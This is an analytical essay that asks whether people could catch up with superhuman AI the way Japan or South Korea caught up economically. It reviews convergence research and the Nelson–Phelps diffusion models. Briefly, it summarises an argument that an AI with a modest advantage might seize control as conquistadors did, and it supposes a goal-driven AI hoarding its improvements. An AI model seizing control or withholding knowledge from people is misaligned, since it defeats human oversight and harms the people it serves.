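# Technological catch-up between nations as a precedent for closing the gap between humans and AI

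## What would it mean for people to catch up with AI?

Technological catch-up happens when a country narrows the gap with the world's most advanced economies, mainly by adopting methods that others have already worked out. Japan did this after 1868, and South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore did it in the second half of the twentieth century. Many poor countries never have. Income per head in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali in 1800 and is roughly twenty-five times that in Mali today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

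People may come to lag behind AI roughly as a poor country lags behind a rich one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Such a system would be a superintelligence, which Scientific American describes as one that surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. People would then be behind, but they might be able to study the system ahead of them, and the question is whether they could catch up as some nations did.

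Economists call the party with the most advanced technology the leader, and a party behind it that may learn from it a follower. The frontier is the most advanced technology or ability that exists at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of existing knowledge to those who lack it. For example, when a mill buys a foreign loom and its engineers learn to build another, the technology has diffused but the frontier has not moved. For decades people led and AI followed, learning largely from human examples, but in some fields they have already switched roles. In the board game Go, AI struggled against human players for years, then matched them and quickly surpassed them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that this pattern will recur in one field after another.

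How far the pattern has gone depends on the field. GPQA is a set of difficult questions that 61 specialists wrote to test reasoning in biology, physics and chemistry. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the best models of early 2023 did little better on it than random guessing, and that two years later the best models outscored people who had or were working towards a doctorate in those sciences. GPQA is a rough measure, because experts might dispute the answers to up to a quarter of its questions. On research engineering, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which AI agents of that time beat human experts at short tasks, while the humans made better use of a longer time limit. Coefficient Giving wrote in August 2026 that AI "is now much better at cognitive than physical tasks", and its growth forecast depends on the further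 assumption that robots will come to do most physical jobs almost as well as people.

The frontier may not keep moving forever. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "technological maturity" for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Little would then remain to invent, so a follower that kept learning would have a fixed target.

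### Three ways to measure a gap

Take a follower whose output per worker is 50 when the frontier stands at 100. Measured as a ratio, the leader is at twice the follower's level. Measured as a difference, the gap is 50 units. The third measure is the lag, the time that has passed since the leader was where the follower is now, and the two levels alone do not determine it, because it depends on how fast the frontier has been moving. If the frontier has grown at a steady rate $g$, compounding continuously, and the leader stands at $R$ times the follower's level, then the lag is

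$$L = \frac{\ln R}{g}.$$

For a follower at half the frontier, $\ln R$ is about 0.69. The lag is about 35 years if the frontier grows 2% a year, and about 3.5 years if it grows 20% a year. The proportional gap is the same in both cases, and the second looks smaller only when measured in years.

A gap can widen by one of these measures while staying the same by another. Suppose the leader starts at 100, the follower starts at 50, and both grow at 2% a year, compounded continuously. After 35 years the leader is at about 200 and the follower at about 100, so the difference has doubled while the ratio and the lag have not changed. Now suppose the follower stays 35 years behind while the frontier grows at 20% instead of 2%. After 35 years of this faster growth, the ratio has risen from two to about 1,100.

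Coefficient Giving's argument about poor countries rests on this last effect. It compares them to a cyclist riding thirty seconds behind another. When the leader reaches a descent, the time gap stays the same but the distance between the riders grows. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, AI gradually raises growth in rich economies to 18% a year, and poor economies get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The size of this loss depends heavily on the 18% figure, which is for a fully automated economy. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put annual growth in 2050 at about 5% even in a scenario of rapid progress.

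A follower also cannot infer from its lag how long catching up would take. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two rival countries developing advanced AI, with the follower starting six months behind. If the leader halted, the follower would still need twelve months to draw level, because it would have less knowledge to borrow as the gap narrowed and would have to rely more on its own slower research. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them to calculate that diffusion of the leader's knowledge supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That percentage is therefore derived from the scenario, not measured in any country.

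All of this assumes that there is a scale to measure on. Output per worker can be measured in dollars, but it is much less clear whether intelligence has a scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. That seems too strong, since people and machines can be compared task by task, by games won or questions answered, and the definition of superintelligence requires only that AI be ahead on nearly all tasks. But Kelly's point does count against any claim that AI is, say, three times as capable as people overall. His objection affects the lag in years least, because measuring a lag requires only an ordering, namely whether the AI of a given year already matched what the best people can do today. In Go, where AI passed the top professionals in 2016, this measure puts people up to ten years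 behind, with no need to define "twice as good at Go".

### With AI's help, or without it

"People" is also ambiguous. The abilities in question could be what people can do with AI, as when a doctor reads scans with a program or a government takes advice from one, or what human minds can do by themselves. Often one of these is catching up while the other is not.

A similar split exists among nations, since a country can raise its output with imported machines that nobody there could build. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models this for AI. In the model, firms in a country without its own computing infrastructure use a foreign language model through a web page, and the effectiveness of AI in that economy then moves towards the global frontier at a speed that depends on diffusion. Such a country might come close to the frontier in what it produces but remain far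 from it in what it could make alone.

A person can also go a long way by that route, since anyone with access to a system can obtain its answers. But if the person only passes on the system's answers, the pair performs at the AI's level, and without access the gap is as large as before. The pair's performance and the person's own ability may even move in opposite directions. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and delegation to AI with separate equations, each depending on the other. Past a critical threshold in that model, the loss of skill reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. This result is mathematical, and the model's two main rates still need to be measured. The paper lists randomised trials of AI access among its next steps.

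Catching up unaided looks harder, if only because of speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster technological progress doesn't speed up human thought, conversation or learning. They imagine a century with all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, which is roughly how a tenfold acceleration would feel to people who still understood and decided things at their usual pace. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a good deal, but they think the speed of human brains will still hold decisions back.

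Biology or implants might change the human mind itself. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, flatly answers no. It compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares favour research on human enhancement and grant that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but they object that the fast cars come first. Nations trying to catch up have faced the same difficulty when the leader kept advancing, and some caught up anyway, so the objection is only as strong as the claim that enhancement will stay much slower than AI development.

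### The argument in five premises

Nobody seems to have argued in print that people could catch up with AI the way some poor nations caught up with rich ones. In related work, Gan compares a leading and a following country that both have AI programmes, and Coefficient Giving writes about poor countries that adopt AI late. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, does use gaps between societies as a precedent for AI, but for conquest rather than catch-up. The conquistadors took large territories quickly, and Kokotajlo argues that an AI system with a modest advantage might do the same. Kokotajlo, who was not a historian, added that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

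The argument for catch-up therefore has to be a reconstruction. It needs at least these premises:

1. Some nations have closed most of a large technological gap with the leaders of their day.
2. They could do so because copying a method costs less than inventing it.
3. A similar channel runs from AI to people, so that people can learn what AI systems have found out or can do.
4. Nobody shuts that channel, whether for lack of will or lack of power.
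5. Nothing caps the follower at a level below the frontier.

If all five hold, people could close most of a gap with AI, given enough time and effort.

History bears directly on the claims about nations and copying. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* summarises the usual evidence: Britain industrialised very slowly because it had to invent everything, Japan went faster, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still. We would expect this order if each latecomer had more to copy. But these countries all succeeded, and the record for a country like Mali looks very different.

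The analogy needs separate evidence that knowledge can pass from AI to people, because a nation does not need any one person to learn everything. It can send some people to learn shipbuilding and others to learn chemistry, and it can hire foreigners to teach both. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) stresses that one person can master only a small subset of fields, and that there is no simple way to transfer skills between people so that one of them has them all. This is less of an obstacle for people as a group, provided that what AI has to teach can be divided into parts that individuals can learn.

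A leader might choose to keep its technology from followers. *Fund UberTool?* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, imagines a company that plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements for itself. An AI company could behave this way today. So might a sufficiently capable AI system with goals of its own, a possibility with no counterpart in the history of trade between countries.

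Of the five claims, the claim that nothing limits how far a follower can advance is probably the most open to challenge. A Japanese engineer in the 1880s could learn whatever a British one understood because they had the same kind of brain, but people and AI do not. *Human ≠ AGI* holds that there are domains in which humans could not even meaningfully take part, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* attributes the widening gap after parity to hardware, whose speed, memory and focus a brain cannot match. Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* includes the suggestion that humanity may already be nearing the genetic limits of intelligence. In the essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, by contrast, Vinding thinks there are many ways in which it is false to compare people facing AI to chimpanzees facing people, a common analogy in which AI's actions are as inscrutable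 to us as science and politics are to chimpanzees. If Vinding is right, people might still understand what AI does long after it has overtaken them.

Two points about a cap hold whoever is right here. Even a cap far above present human ability would defeat the argument, because a frontier that keeps rising will eventually pass any fixed level. A cap also limits unaided people much more than people using AI, who can act on results they could never have reached alone. But people using AI depend more on continued access to it, because they lose the abilities it gives them when that access ends.

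## Why can a poorer country grow faster, and how often has one caught up?

The first two premises of the argument for catch-up are about nations. Nearly all economists accept that copying a method is cheaper than inventing it, but they have argued for forty years about how many countries have gained much from copying.

### The advantage of backwardness

A follower can grow faster than the leader because the leader has already done the inventing. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave an early account of it in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). Germany took up machine industry several decades after Britain, so it got technology that already worked, without going through Britain's failures, and could build its factories and railways to recent designs. Britain was held back by having gone first. Its railways kept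 running small goods wagons when larger ones would have been cheaper, because sidings, terminals and loading gear all over the country fitted the small ones, and no single owner gained much by changing only its own part.

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Gerschenkron (1962) asked how latecomers manage to industrialise at all. He argued that they tend to industrialise faster than the countries before them, and with different institutions, because they are late. He thought Marx was half right to claim that the advanced country shows the backward one its future, since Germany followed Britain's path only in a broad sense.

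The difference in institutions comes from what the latecomer lacks. *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (Baumol, 1986) notes that an English textile entrepreneur of the eighteenth century could start with a few hundred pounds, about 100,000 dollars in 1980 money. Private entrepreneurs had accumulated sums like that. A German steelworks a century later cost far more, so large investment banks gathered the savings and financed the industry. Russia's banks were too weak to do this, so the state raised the money through taxes and drove industrialisation itself. *Review of Gerschenkron 1962* (Fishlow, 2003) takes the central idea of Gerschenkron's book to be that backwardness leads a country to find substitutes for the supposed prerequisites of growth.

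If Gerschenkron was right, a country that lacks the conditions Britain had may still industrialise by finding substitutes for them. His cases support only that possibility, because Britain, Germany and Russia all industrialised. They cannot show how many backward countries looked for substitutes and found none.

*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains exactly why the follower's gains should be larger than the leader's, which neither Veblen nor Gerschenkron had done. It starts from a simplified world in which output per worker depends only on the technology built into a country's machines. The leader always buys the newest machines, so its twenty-year-old machines contain twenty-year-old technology. The follower has been buying designs that were already out of date, so its twenty-year-old machines contain technology that is more than twenty years old.

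Suppose the frontier advances 2% a year, compounded continuously, and every machine lasts twenty years. When the leader replaces a machine, output on it rises by about 49%, which is the frontier's gain over those twenty years. If the follower's machine was thirty years behind the frontier when it was bought, it is fifty years behind when it wears out, and replacing it with the newest model raises output by about 172%. The follower can make this leap only once, because its next replacement will also swap a twenty-year-old frontier design for a new one and gain the same 49%. Abramovitz therefore describes catch-up as self-limiting, because the follower's gains shrink as it approaches the leader.

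He adds several reasons the advantage can be larger than this. New technology makes investment more profitable and machines cheaper relative to labour, so the follower also tends to accumulate machines faster. As output grows, the follower can use methods that are profitable only on a large scale. It can copy ways of organising work as well as equipment. A poor country also usually has more people in farming and petty trade than it needs, and output rises when the surplus workers move to factories, even if nobody learns anything new.

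### Catching up by saving

The standard model of economic growth, which the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956, also implies that a poor country can grow faster than a rich one, but for a reason unrelated to learning. In the model, each addition to a worker's capital raises output by less than the one before. In a common version, output per worker is proportional to the cube root of capital per worker. A country with an eighth of the leader's capital per worker then produces half as much per worker, but a new machine there adds four times as much output as the same machine would in the leading country. If the two countries save at similar rates, the poorer one grows faster until it has as much capital as its savings can maintain.

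Both countries in this example already have the same technology. The poor one is short of equipment and could catch up without any contact with the rich one. Abramovitz's follower lags in the technology it knows how to use, so it depends on obtaining the leader's technology and learning to use it. A person trying to learn from a more capable AI is in the same position, so any past catch-up that came from accumulating capital is a weaker precedent.

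It is hard to say how much of the growth came from learning to use new technology and how much from accumulating capital. New technology mostly comes built into new machines, so a country that invests heavily does both at once. The statistics most economists use, output per head or per hour, do not separate the two.

### Technologically backward but socially advanced

This simple hypothesis implies that the poorest countries should grow fastest, but they have not. Abramovitz's explanation is that whatever kept a country from reaching the leader's level in the past probably still holds it back when it tries to adopt the leader's methods. He called the qualities these countries lack social capability, a term he took from the economists Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It covers technical competence, which years of schooling may roughly measure, and political, commercial, industrial and financial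 institutions. In particular, he had in mind experience of running large enterprises, and markets able to raise capital for them. He concluded that a country has strong potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

Abramovitz acknowledged the weakness of social capability as a concept, writing that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it." If we judge a country's social capability by its later growth, the claim that capable countries catch up is true by definition and explains nothing. Abramovitz thought he could avoid this problem in some cases. Western Europe and Japan after 1945 had educated workers and long experience of industry, so one could have said in advance that they were able to use the best American methods. That judgement is much harder to make about South Korea in 1955, for example.

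Social capability can also change during catch-up. Institutions limit which technologies a country can use, but the chance to use better ones puts pressure on those institutions to change, and people learn by trying. The follower's ability to absorb technology then grows even as the backlog of technology left to adopt shrinks, so it may keep growing fast for longer than the machine example suggests, or even pass the leader. But established firms, unions and professions lose from change and try to prevent it, which slows catch-up. The economist Mancur Olson therefore argued that defeat in war can help growth by removing groups with an interest in the old methods.

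Even a capable country with a large backlog of technology to adopt may catch up slowly. The pace depends on trade, foreign investment and other ways knowledge spreads, on how easily workers can change jobs and move, and on whether demand is strong enough for firms to keep investing.

### Technology that suits the leader

A follower country may understand a technology well and still have little use for it. Abramovitz used this to explain why the United States stayed so far ahead for so long. The most promising methods of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries saved labour, used a lot of capital and raw materials, and were most profitable at very large scale. The United States had abundant land, timber, minerals and capital, and a big population with unusually similar tastes. European countries had smaller markets and fewer resources, so a factory that was profitable in Ohio might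 have lost money in Denmark.

Susanto Basu and David Weil's *Appropriate Technology and Growth* (1998) models technologies that each suit a particular amount of capital per worker. Improving a high-speed train, for example, does nothing for a country that moves its goods by bicycle and ox-cart. Knowledge crosses borders freely in the model, but a poor country has to accumulate enough capital to use methods similar to those at the frontier before it can catch up by learning from them. A rise in saving can therefore set off a period of rapid growth, as the country becomes able to use techniques that others have already perfected.

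In *Inappropriate Technology* (2022), Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry tested the idea on farming. Crop research concentrates on the pests and diseases of the rich countries that do most of it. Maize breeders in the United States have worked hard on the corn rootworm, while the stem borers that damage African maize get much less attention. Moscona and Sastry measured how much each country's crop pests differ from those of the countries where the research takes place. Countries with more different pests received fewer new plant varieties, and their farmers produced less. This is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor countries, because which insects live where has little to do with the quality of a country's schools or courts. But local conditions matter a great deal in farming, and a spreadsheet or a vaccine probably loses less of its usefulness when it moves to another country.

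A more advanced neighbour gives a country more to copy, but it can also harm that country directly. Abramovitz gives the example of Ireland, where cheap British factory cotton ruined the linen industry and young men left for jobs in Britain and America. Modern growth in Ireland was long delayed.

### Sixteen countries over a century

Abramovitz could test the hypothesis because the economic historian Angus Maddison had just published estimates of output per hour worked from 1870 to 1979 for sixteen countries: twelve in Western Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Abramovitz ranked the countries by output per hour at the start of a period and again by growth during it. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the most backward country grew fastest, the next most backward second fastest, and so on. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation between the two rankings.

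| Period | Rank correlation between starting level and growth |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −0.59 |
| 1913–1938 | −0.70 |
| 1938–1950 | +0.48 |
| 1950–1979 | −0.92 |
| 1870–1979 | −0.97 |

The relation is almost perfect over the whole period. Productivity levels also converged. Among the fifteen countries other than the United States, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.5 in 1870 to 0.15 in 1979. It rose only once between Maddison's key years, across the Second World War.

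The −0.97 correlation may overstate the advantage of backwardness, because estimates for 1870 are rough. If Maddison put a country's 1870 level too low, its growth since 1870 comes out too high. Such errors produce a negative correlation even if backwardness confers no advantage. Abramovitz knew this, and pointed out that random errors of equal size at both dates would not also make the levels converge. The fall in dispersion is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation.

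But between 1870 and 1979 the same countries did not, on average, gain on the leader. Mean output per hour in the other fifteen was 77% of the American level in 1870, 46% in 1950 and 75% in 1979. Abramovitz thought that even these figures overstated their progress. Half of American workers were in farming in 1870, and the country owed much of its early lead to good land. By 1979 only about 3.5% of American workers were in farming, and land hardly mattered. If the others had not gained on the United States while it was losing this advantage, they must have lost ground to it in the things a follower can copy.

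For a century, the follower countries mostly converged on each other, as the most backward rose and some early leaders fell behind. Australia produced 86% more per hour than the United States in 1870 but only 2% more in 1913, and by 1979 Britain had dropped ten places in the ranking of sixteen countries. The catch-up hypothesis predicts smaller gaps, but not the many changes of rank that occurred.

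Abramovitz attributed the weak relation before 1913 to farming, which made output depend on land, and to a lack of the skills and institutions that modern industry needed. The wars and the Depression then interrupted whatever catch-up was under way, and the average gap behind the United States widened by 39% between 1938 and 1950. The conditions for catch-up all came together only after that. The backlog of unused American technology was very large, Europeans and Japanese had the education and experience to exploit it, and governments opened trade and kept investment high. The fast catch-up that people usually have in mind took place in about 25 years of a 109-year period, and it closed a gap that the war had partly created.

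### A sample chosen by its success

Baumol worked with the same figures in the same year and drew a bolder conclusion. He fitted a line relating growth from 1870 to 1979 to output per hour in 1870:

$$\text{growth rate} = 5.25 - 0.75\,\ln(\text{output per hour in 1870}), \qquad R^2 = 0.88.$$

The growth rate is in per cent a year, and the starting level accounts for 88% of the variation in growth between the sixteen countries ($R^2$). According to the equation, a country half as productive as another in 1870 grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. Over 109 years, this shrinks a productivity ratio of two to about 1.13 and closes roughly four fifths of any proportional gap. The ratio between the top and bottom countries fell from about eight (Australia to Japan) to about two (the United States to Japan).

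A country's productivity level in 1870 explained most of its later growth, leaving little for free markets, high investment or government policy to explain. Hardly anything a country did seemed to matter. Baumol preferred another reading, in which policy does matter but its benefits spill over, so when one industrial country invests and innovates, the others soon gain almost as much. If he is right, the leader's knowledge spreads to anybody able to use it, which is what an optimist about learning from AI would hope for.

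Those sixteen countries are a biased sample. Maddison had collected long series for countries that were rich by the late twentieth century and had good historical statistics. A country that was poor in 1870 could be included only if it grew fast, as Japan did. Countries that looked at least as promising in 1870 but then stagnated were left out. Any sample chosen by where countries ended up will show convergence, whether or not backwardness helps a country grow.

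De Long (1988), in a comment also titled *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, repeated the exercise with countries chosen by their initial wealth, taking those at least as rich as Finland in 1870. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. The relation between starting level and growth became much weaker, and it disappeared once he allowed for errors in the 1870 figures.

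Abramovitz and Baumol had both seen the problem. Abramovitz called his own sample biased and doubted that a wider one would show the same tendency. Baumol, answering an objection from the economist Paul Romer, reported that the richest countries of 1950 or 1960 had converged by 1980 even when he chose them by their starting income, though less strongly. Among 72 countries for 1950–1980 he found no relation between starting income and growth, and he wrote in his abstract that less developed countries seemed not to have shared in the convergence. He later accepted De Long's criticism, and in 1988 he and the economist Edward Wolff showed that there was still convergence among a small group of the richest countries chosen in advance. The poorer countries of Europe had also grown much faster since 1950 than middle-income Latin American countries.

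The narrower finding that survived the dispute is that countries already similar to the leader tend to converge on it. Economists call this conditional convergence. In the regressions that became standard in the 1990s, poorer countries did grow faster once researchers held constant factors such as investment, schooling and population growth. Abramovitz made a similar point qualitatively with his concept of social capability.

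Lant Pritchett (1997) then looked at the whole world in *Divergence, Big Time*. Most poor countries have no income statistics for 1870, so he estimated the lowest income they could have had. No population can live for long on much less than about 250 dollars a year per person, in 1985 purchasing power, so he took this as the minimum for any country in 1870. On that assumption, the ratio of income per person in the richest country to that in the poorest rose from about 9 in 1870 to about 45 in 1990. The exact minimum is open to argument, but no plausible one reverses the result. Britain's growing lead over Mali is a typical case.

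Citing Japan or South Korea as a precedent for people catching up with AI introduces the same selection bias as in Maddison's data. These countries show that catching up is possible, but to judge how likely it was for a country far behind in 1870 or 1950, we also need to include the countries that didn't catch up.

### Technology arrives, but people use less of it

One possible explanation for Pritchett's divergence is that new technology did not reach poor countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) checked this in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, with data on fifteen technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity and computers, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies. They estimated that differences in adoption account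 for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries' incomes did not catch up with those of rich countries, even though new inventions were reaching them sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) separates the lag before a technology arrives from how intensively people use it afterwards. Two countries may both have mobile phones, for example, but nearly every adult has one in the first country and only one adult in five in the second. Over two centuries, adoption lags in poor and rich countries moved closer together, while the intensity of use moved further apart. The lags explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and the difference in intensity explains the divergence during the twentieth.

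The lag in years is a poor measure of catch-up, because the date a technology first arrives is a poor guide to how widely people use it. A country can cut the wait for its first power station from fifty years to ten and still fall further behind because most of its people aren't connected to it. The same could easily happen with AI, since nearly everyone may soon have access to it but only some people may learn anything from it.

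Poorer countries may catch up more consistently in manufacturing than in their economies as a whole. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) found that output per worker in manufacturing rose faster in countries where it started lower, even without holding schooling or institutions constant. Across 118 countries the gap closed by about 2.9% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 24 years. Whole economies did not converge in the same way because poor countries employ few people in manufacturing and that share grows slowly. Factories that export have to meet foreign standards and can buy foreign machinery, which may make catching up easier there than in farming or retail.

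However, Rodrik's data mostly cover larger, registered firms, and many people in poor countries make things in small workshops that industrial surveys miss. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi (2022) used figures meant to include all workers for a set of mostly poor countries since 1990. They found that gaps were larger in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole and showed no tendency to close. Their result and Rodrik's can both be true if modern factories catch up while small workshops do not. In that case the exception is much smaller than it looked, since it covers a few well-connected firms.

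### Since 1990

The trend changed around the time Pritchett was writing. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s, without any adjustment for the countries' characteristics. They attribute this mainly to faster and steadier growth in the developing world. They also doubt that countries tend to get stuck in a "middle-income trap", because middle-income countries had grown faster than either rich or poor ones since the 1980s.

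Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021) reached a similar result in *Converging to Convergence*. Poorer countries were falling behind at about 0.5% a year in the decade after 1985, but catching up at about 0.7% a year in the decade after 2005. Unlike Patel and colleagues, they attribute a substantial share of the change to slower growth at the frontier. They also found that schooling, policies and institutions in poorer countries had moved closer to those of rich countries. This fits Abramovitz's account, because followers that were gaining in social capability should have been able to use more of the backlog. But the direct link to growth is weaker than one might expect, since many of the policies and institutions that predicted growth in the older data predict it much less well in the newer data.

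At a convergence rate of 0.7% a year, a proportional gap takes about a century to halve. Kremer, Willis and You count every country equally, so Togo counts as much as India. Weighting countries by population shows much more catch-up in recent decades, because China and India hold over a third of the world's population and both grew fast.

The most recent figures are worse. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* of January 2025 reported that since 2014 average income per head in developing economies other than China and India had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich ones. A year later, the Bank estimated that about one in four developing economies was still poorer per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all rich economies had passed their 2019 level. It projected that income per head in developing economies as a whole would grow about 3% in 2026,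 about a percentage point below the 2000–2019 average, which would leave it at only 12% of the level in advanced economies.

That 3% is still faster than rich economies usually grow, so the group as a whole is converging, but China and India produce much of its output and pull the figure up. For the rest, the era of convergence that Patel and colleagues announced may have lasted about twenty years and owed a lot to high commodity prices and cheap credit. The pandemic and the debts it left make it hard to tell whether the change will last or was just one bad decade.

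### How many countries have done it?

There is no agreed list of countries that have caught up, because the answer depends on the starting date, the income threshold and whether growth from oil counts. The best-known count is in *China 2030* (2013), by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre. Of 101 economies with middling incomes in 1960, thirteen had reached high income by 2008: Equatorial Guinea, Greece, Hong Kong, Ireland, Israel, Japan, Mauritius, Portugal, Puerto Rico, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan. The World Bank's *World Development Report* of 2024 counts 34 economies that have moved from middle to high income since 1990, but more than a third of them had either joined the European Union or found oil. The Bank's threshold for high income is also fixed in real terms, so a country can cross it while falling further behind the United States.

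The thirteen also include some doubtful cases. Equatorial Guinea struck oil, and most of its people remained poor. Puerto Rico is part of the United States. Greece and Portugal have not risen much above half the American level. Ireland did catch up, but its national income figures overstate how far because foreign companies book large profits there.

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore are on almost any list of economies that started far behind the United States and closed more than half of the gap. South Korea and Taiwan had little more than a tenth of American income per head in 1960, and both now have more than three fifths. Whether Spain, Israel and Ireland qualify depends on the starting year. Several other Western European countries closed large gaps after 1945, but much of that was recovery from the war. China has grown faster for its size than any of these, but its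 income per head is still only about three tenths of the American level at comparable prices.

That makes between five and perhaps a dozen successes, out of more than a hundred countries that started well behind. Two of the five surest cases, Hong Kong and Singapore, are port cities with no countryside to modernise. Japan, the earliest of the five, rose from about a fifth of American income per head in 1950 to about four fifths by 1990, but has since fallen back to nearer three fifths.

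## When does a technology gap close, and when does it only stop growing?

Most of the countries that gained on the leader stopped short of its level. Japan levelled off at about four fifths of American income per head and then slipped back. In a simple model from the 1960s, a follower can keep learning from the leader forever without catching up. With a small change to one of the model's terms, the follower doesn't even keep pace.

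### Copying from a moving frontier

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, observed that better-educated farmers in the United States tended to adopt useful innovations earlier. These farmers got more out of farm journals and the government's technical advice, and were better at telling promising ideas from bad ones. Less educated farmers were sensible to wait until their neighbours had tried an innovation. Nelson and Phelps granted that some of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families both educate their children and try new methods. But they concluded that education matters most where people have to adapt to change, because it speeds diffusion. Economists now call a follower's ability to understand, adopt and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity.

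Let $T$ be the frontier, which grows at a steady rate $\lambda$, and let $A$ be the technology the follower actually uses. The simplest assumption is that the follower stays a fixed number of years behind, like Coefficient Giving's cyclist. Nelson and Phelps set out this model and then criticised it. They argued that a firm gains more from adopting new methods the further ahead those methods are, so the lag should depend on the size of that gain.

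In their preferred model the follower closes a fixed fraction $\varphi$ of the remaining gap each year:

$$A' = \varphi\,(T - A).$$

Here $A'$ is the yearly increase in $A$, and $\varphi$ is larger in a better-educated country. Suppose $\varphi$ is 4% and the frontier is at 100. A follower at 50 gains 2 units in a year, or 4%, while a follower at 20 gains 3.2 units, or 16%. The faster growth of the country further behind is called the advantage of backwardness.

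To see where it leads, divide both sides by $A$. The follower's growth rate is

$$\frac{A'}{A} = \varphi\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right).$$

As the follower gets closer, $T/A$ falls and so does its growth. It stops gaining when its growth has dropped to the leader's rate $\lambda$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{A}{T} = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi + \lambda}.$$

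A follower above this ratio grows more slowly than the frontier until it falls back to the ratio, and a follower below it grows faster until it reaches the ratio. In the long run, the follower grows at the same rate as the leader whatever its level of education, which affects only how far behind it stays, and the gap closes completely only if the frontier stops moving.

If the follower closes 4% of the gap each year ($\varphi$) and the frontier grows 2% a year ($\lambda$), the follower settles at two thirds of the frontier's level. If the frontier grows 20% a year, the follower settles at one sixth. To stay at two thirds, it would have to close 40% of the gap each year.

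When the frontier grows faster, a follower's lag in years can shrink even as its output falls relative to the leader's. A follower at two thirds of a frontier growing 2% a year is about 20 years behind, while one at one sixth of a frontier growing 20% a year is about 9 years behind. A follower that moved from the first position to the second could truthfully report that it had more than halved its lag, though its output as a share of the leader's had fallen by three quarters.

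The fall would also be quick. Suppose the follower has settled at two thirds of the frontier's level when the frontier's growth jumps from 2% to 20% a year. Ten years later, the follower is at about 21% of the frontier's level, although its own growth has risen from 2% to about 15% a year. People living there would see the fastest progress in their history while losing most of their relative position.

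Nelson and Phelps used the formula to show that, in their model, education pays only if technology is advancing, and pays more the faster it advances. Doubling $\varphi$ from 4% to 8% raises the follower's long-run level of technology by a fifth when the frontier grows 2% a year, and by about 70% when it grows 20%.

### A follower that is too far behind

The equation is weakest for very poor countries. With $\varphi$ at 4%, a follower at a tenth of the frontier should grow 36% a year, and no country has sustained anything like that. Very poor countries may have a lower $\varphi$, but the form of the equation may also be wrong, because it makes the boost from being behind grow without limit as the follower falls further back.

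Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, set this against a version in which the boost has a ceiling. Nelson and Phelps had been comparing what is known with what firms actually do, and Benhabib and Spiegel applied the idea to countries, with the United States as the leader. They also added a term $g$ for the progress a country would make by its own inventing. Their generalised Nelson–Phelps equation is

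$$\frac{A'}{A} = g + c\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ does the work of $\varphi$. The alternative, called logistic diffusion, is

$$\frac{A'}{A} = g + c\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right).$$

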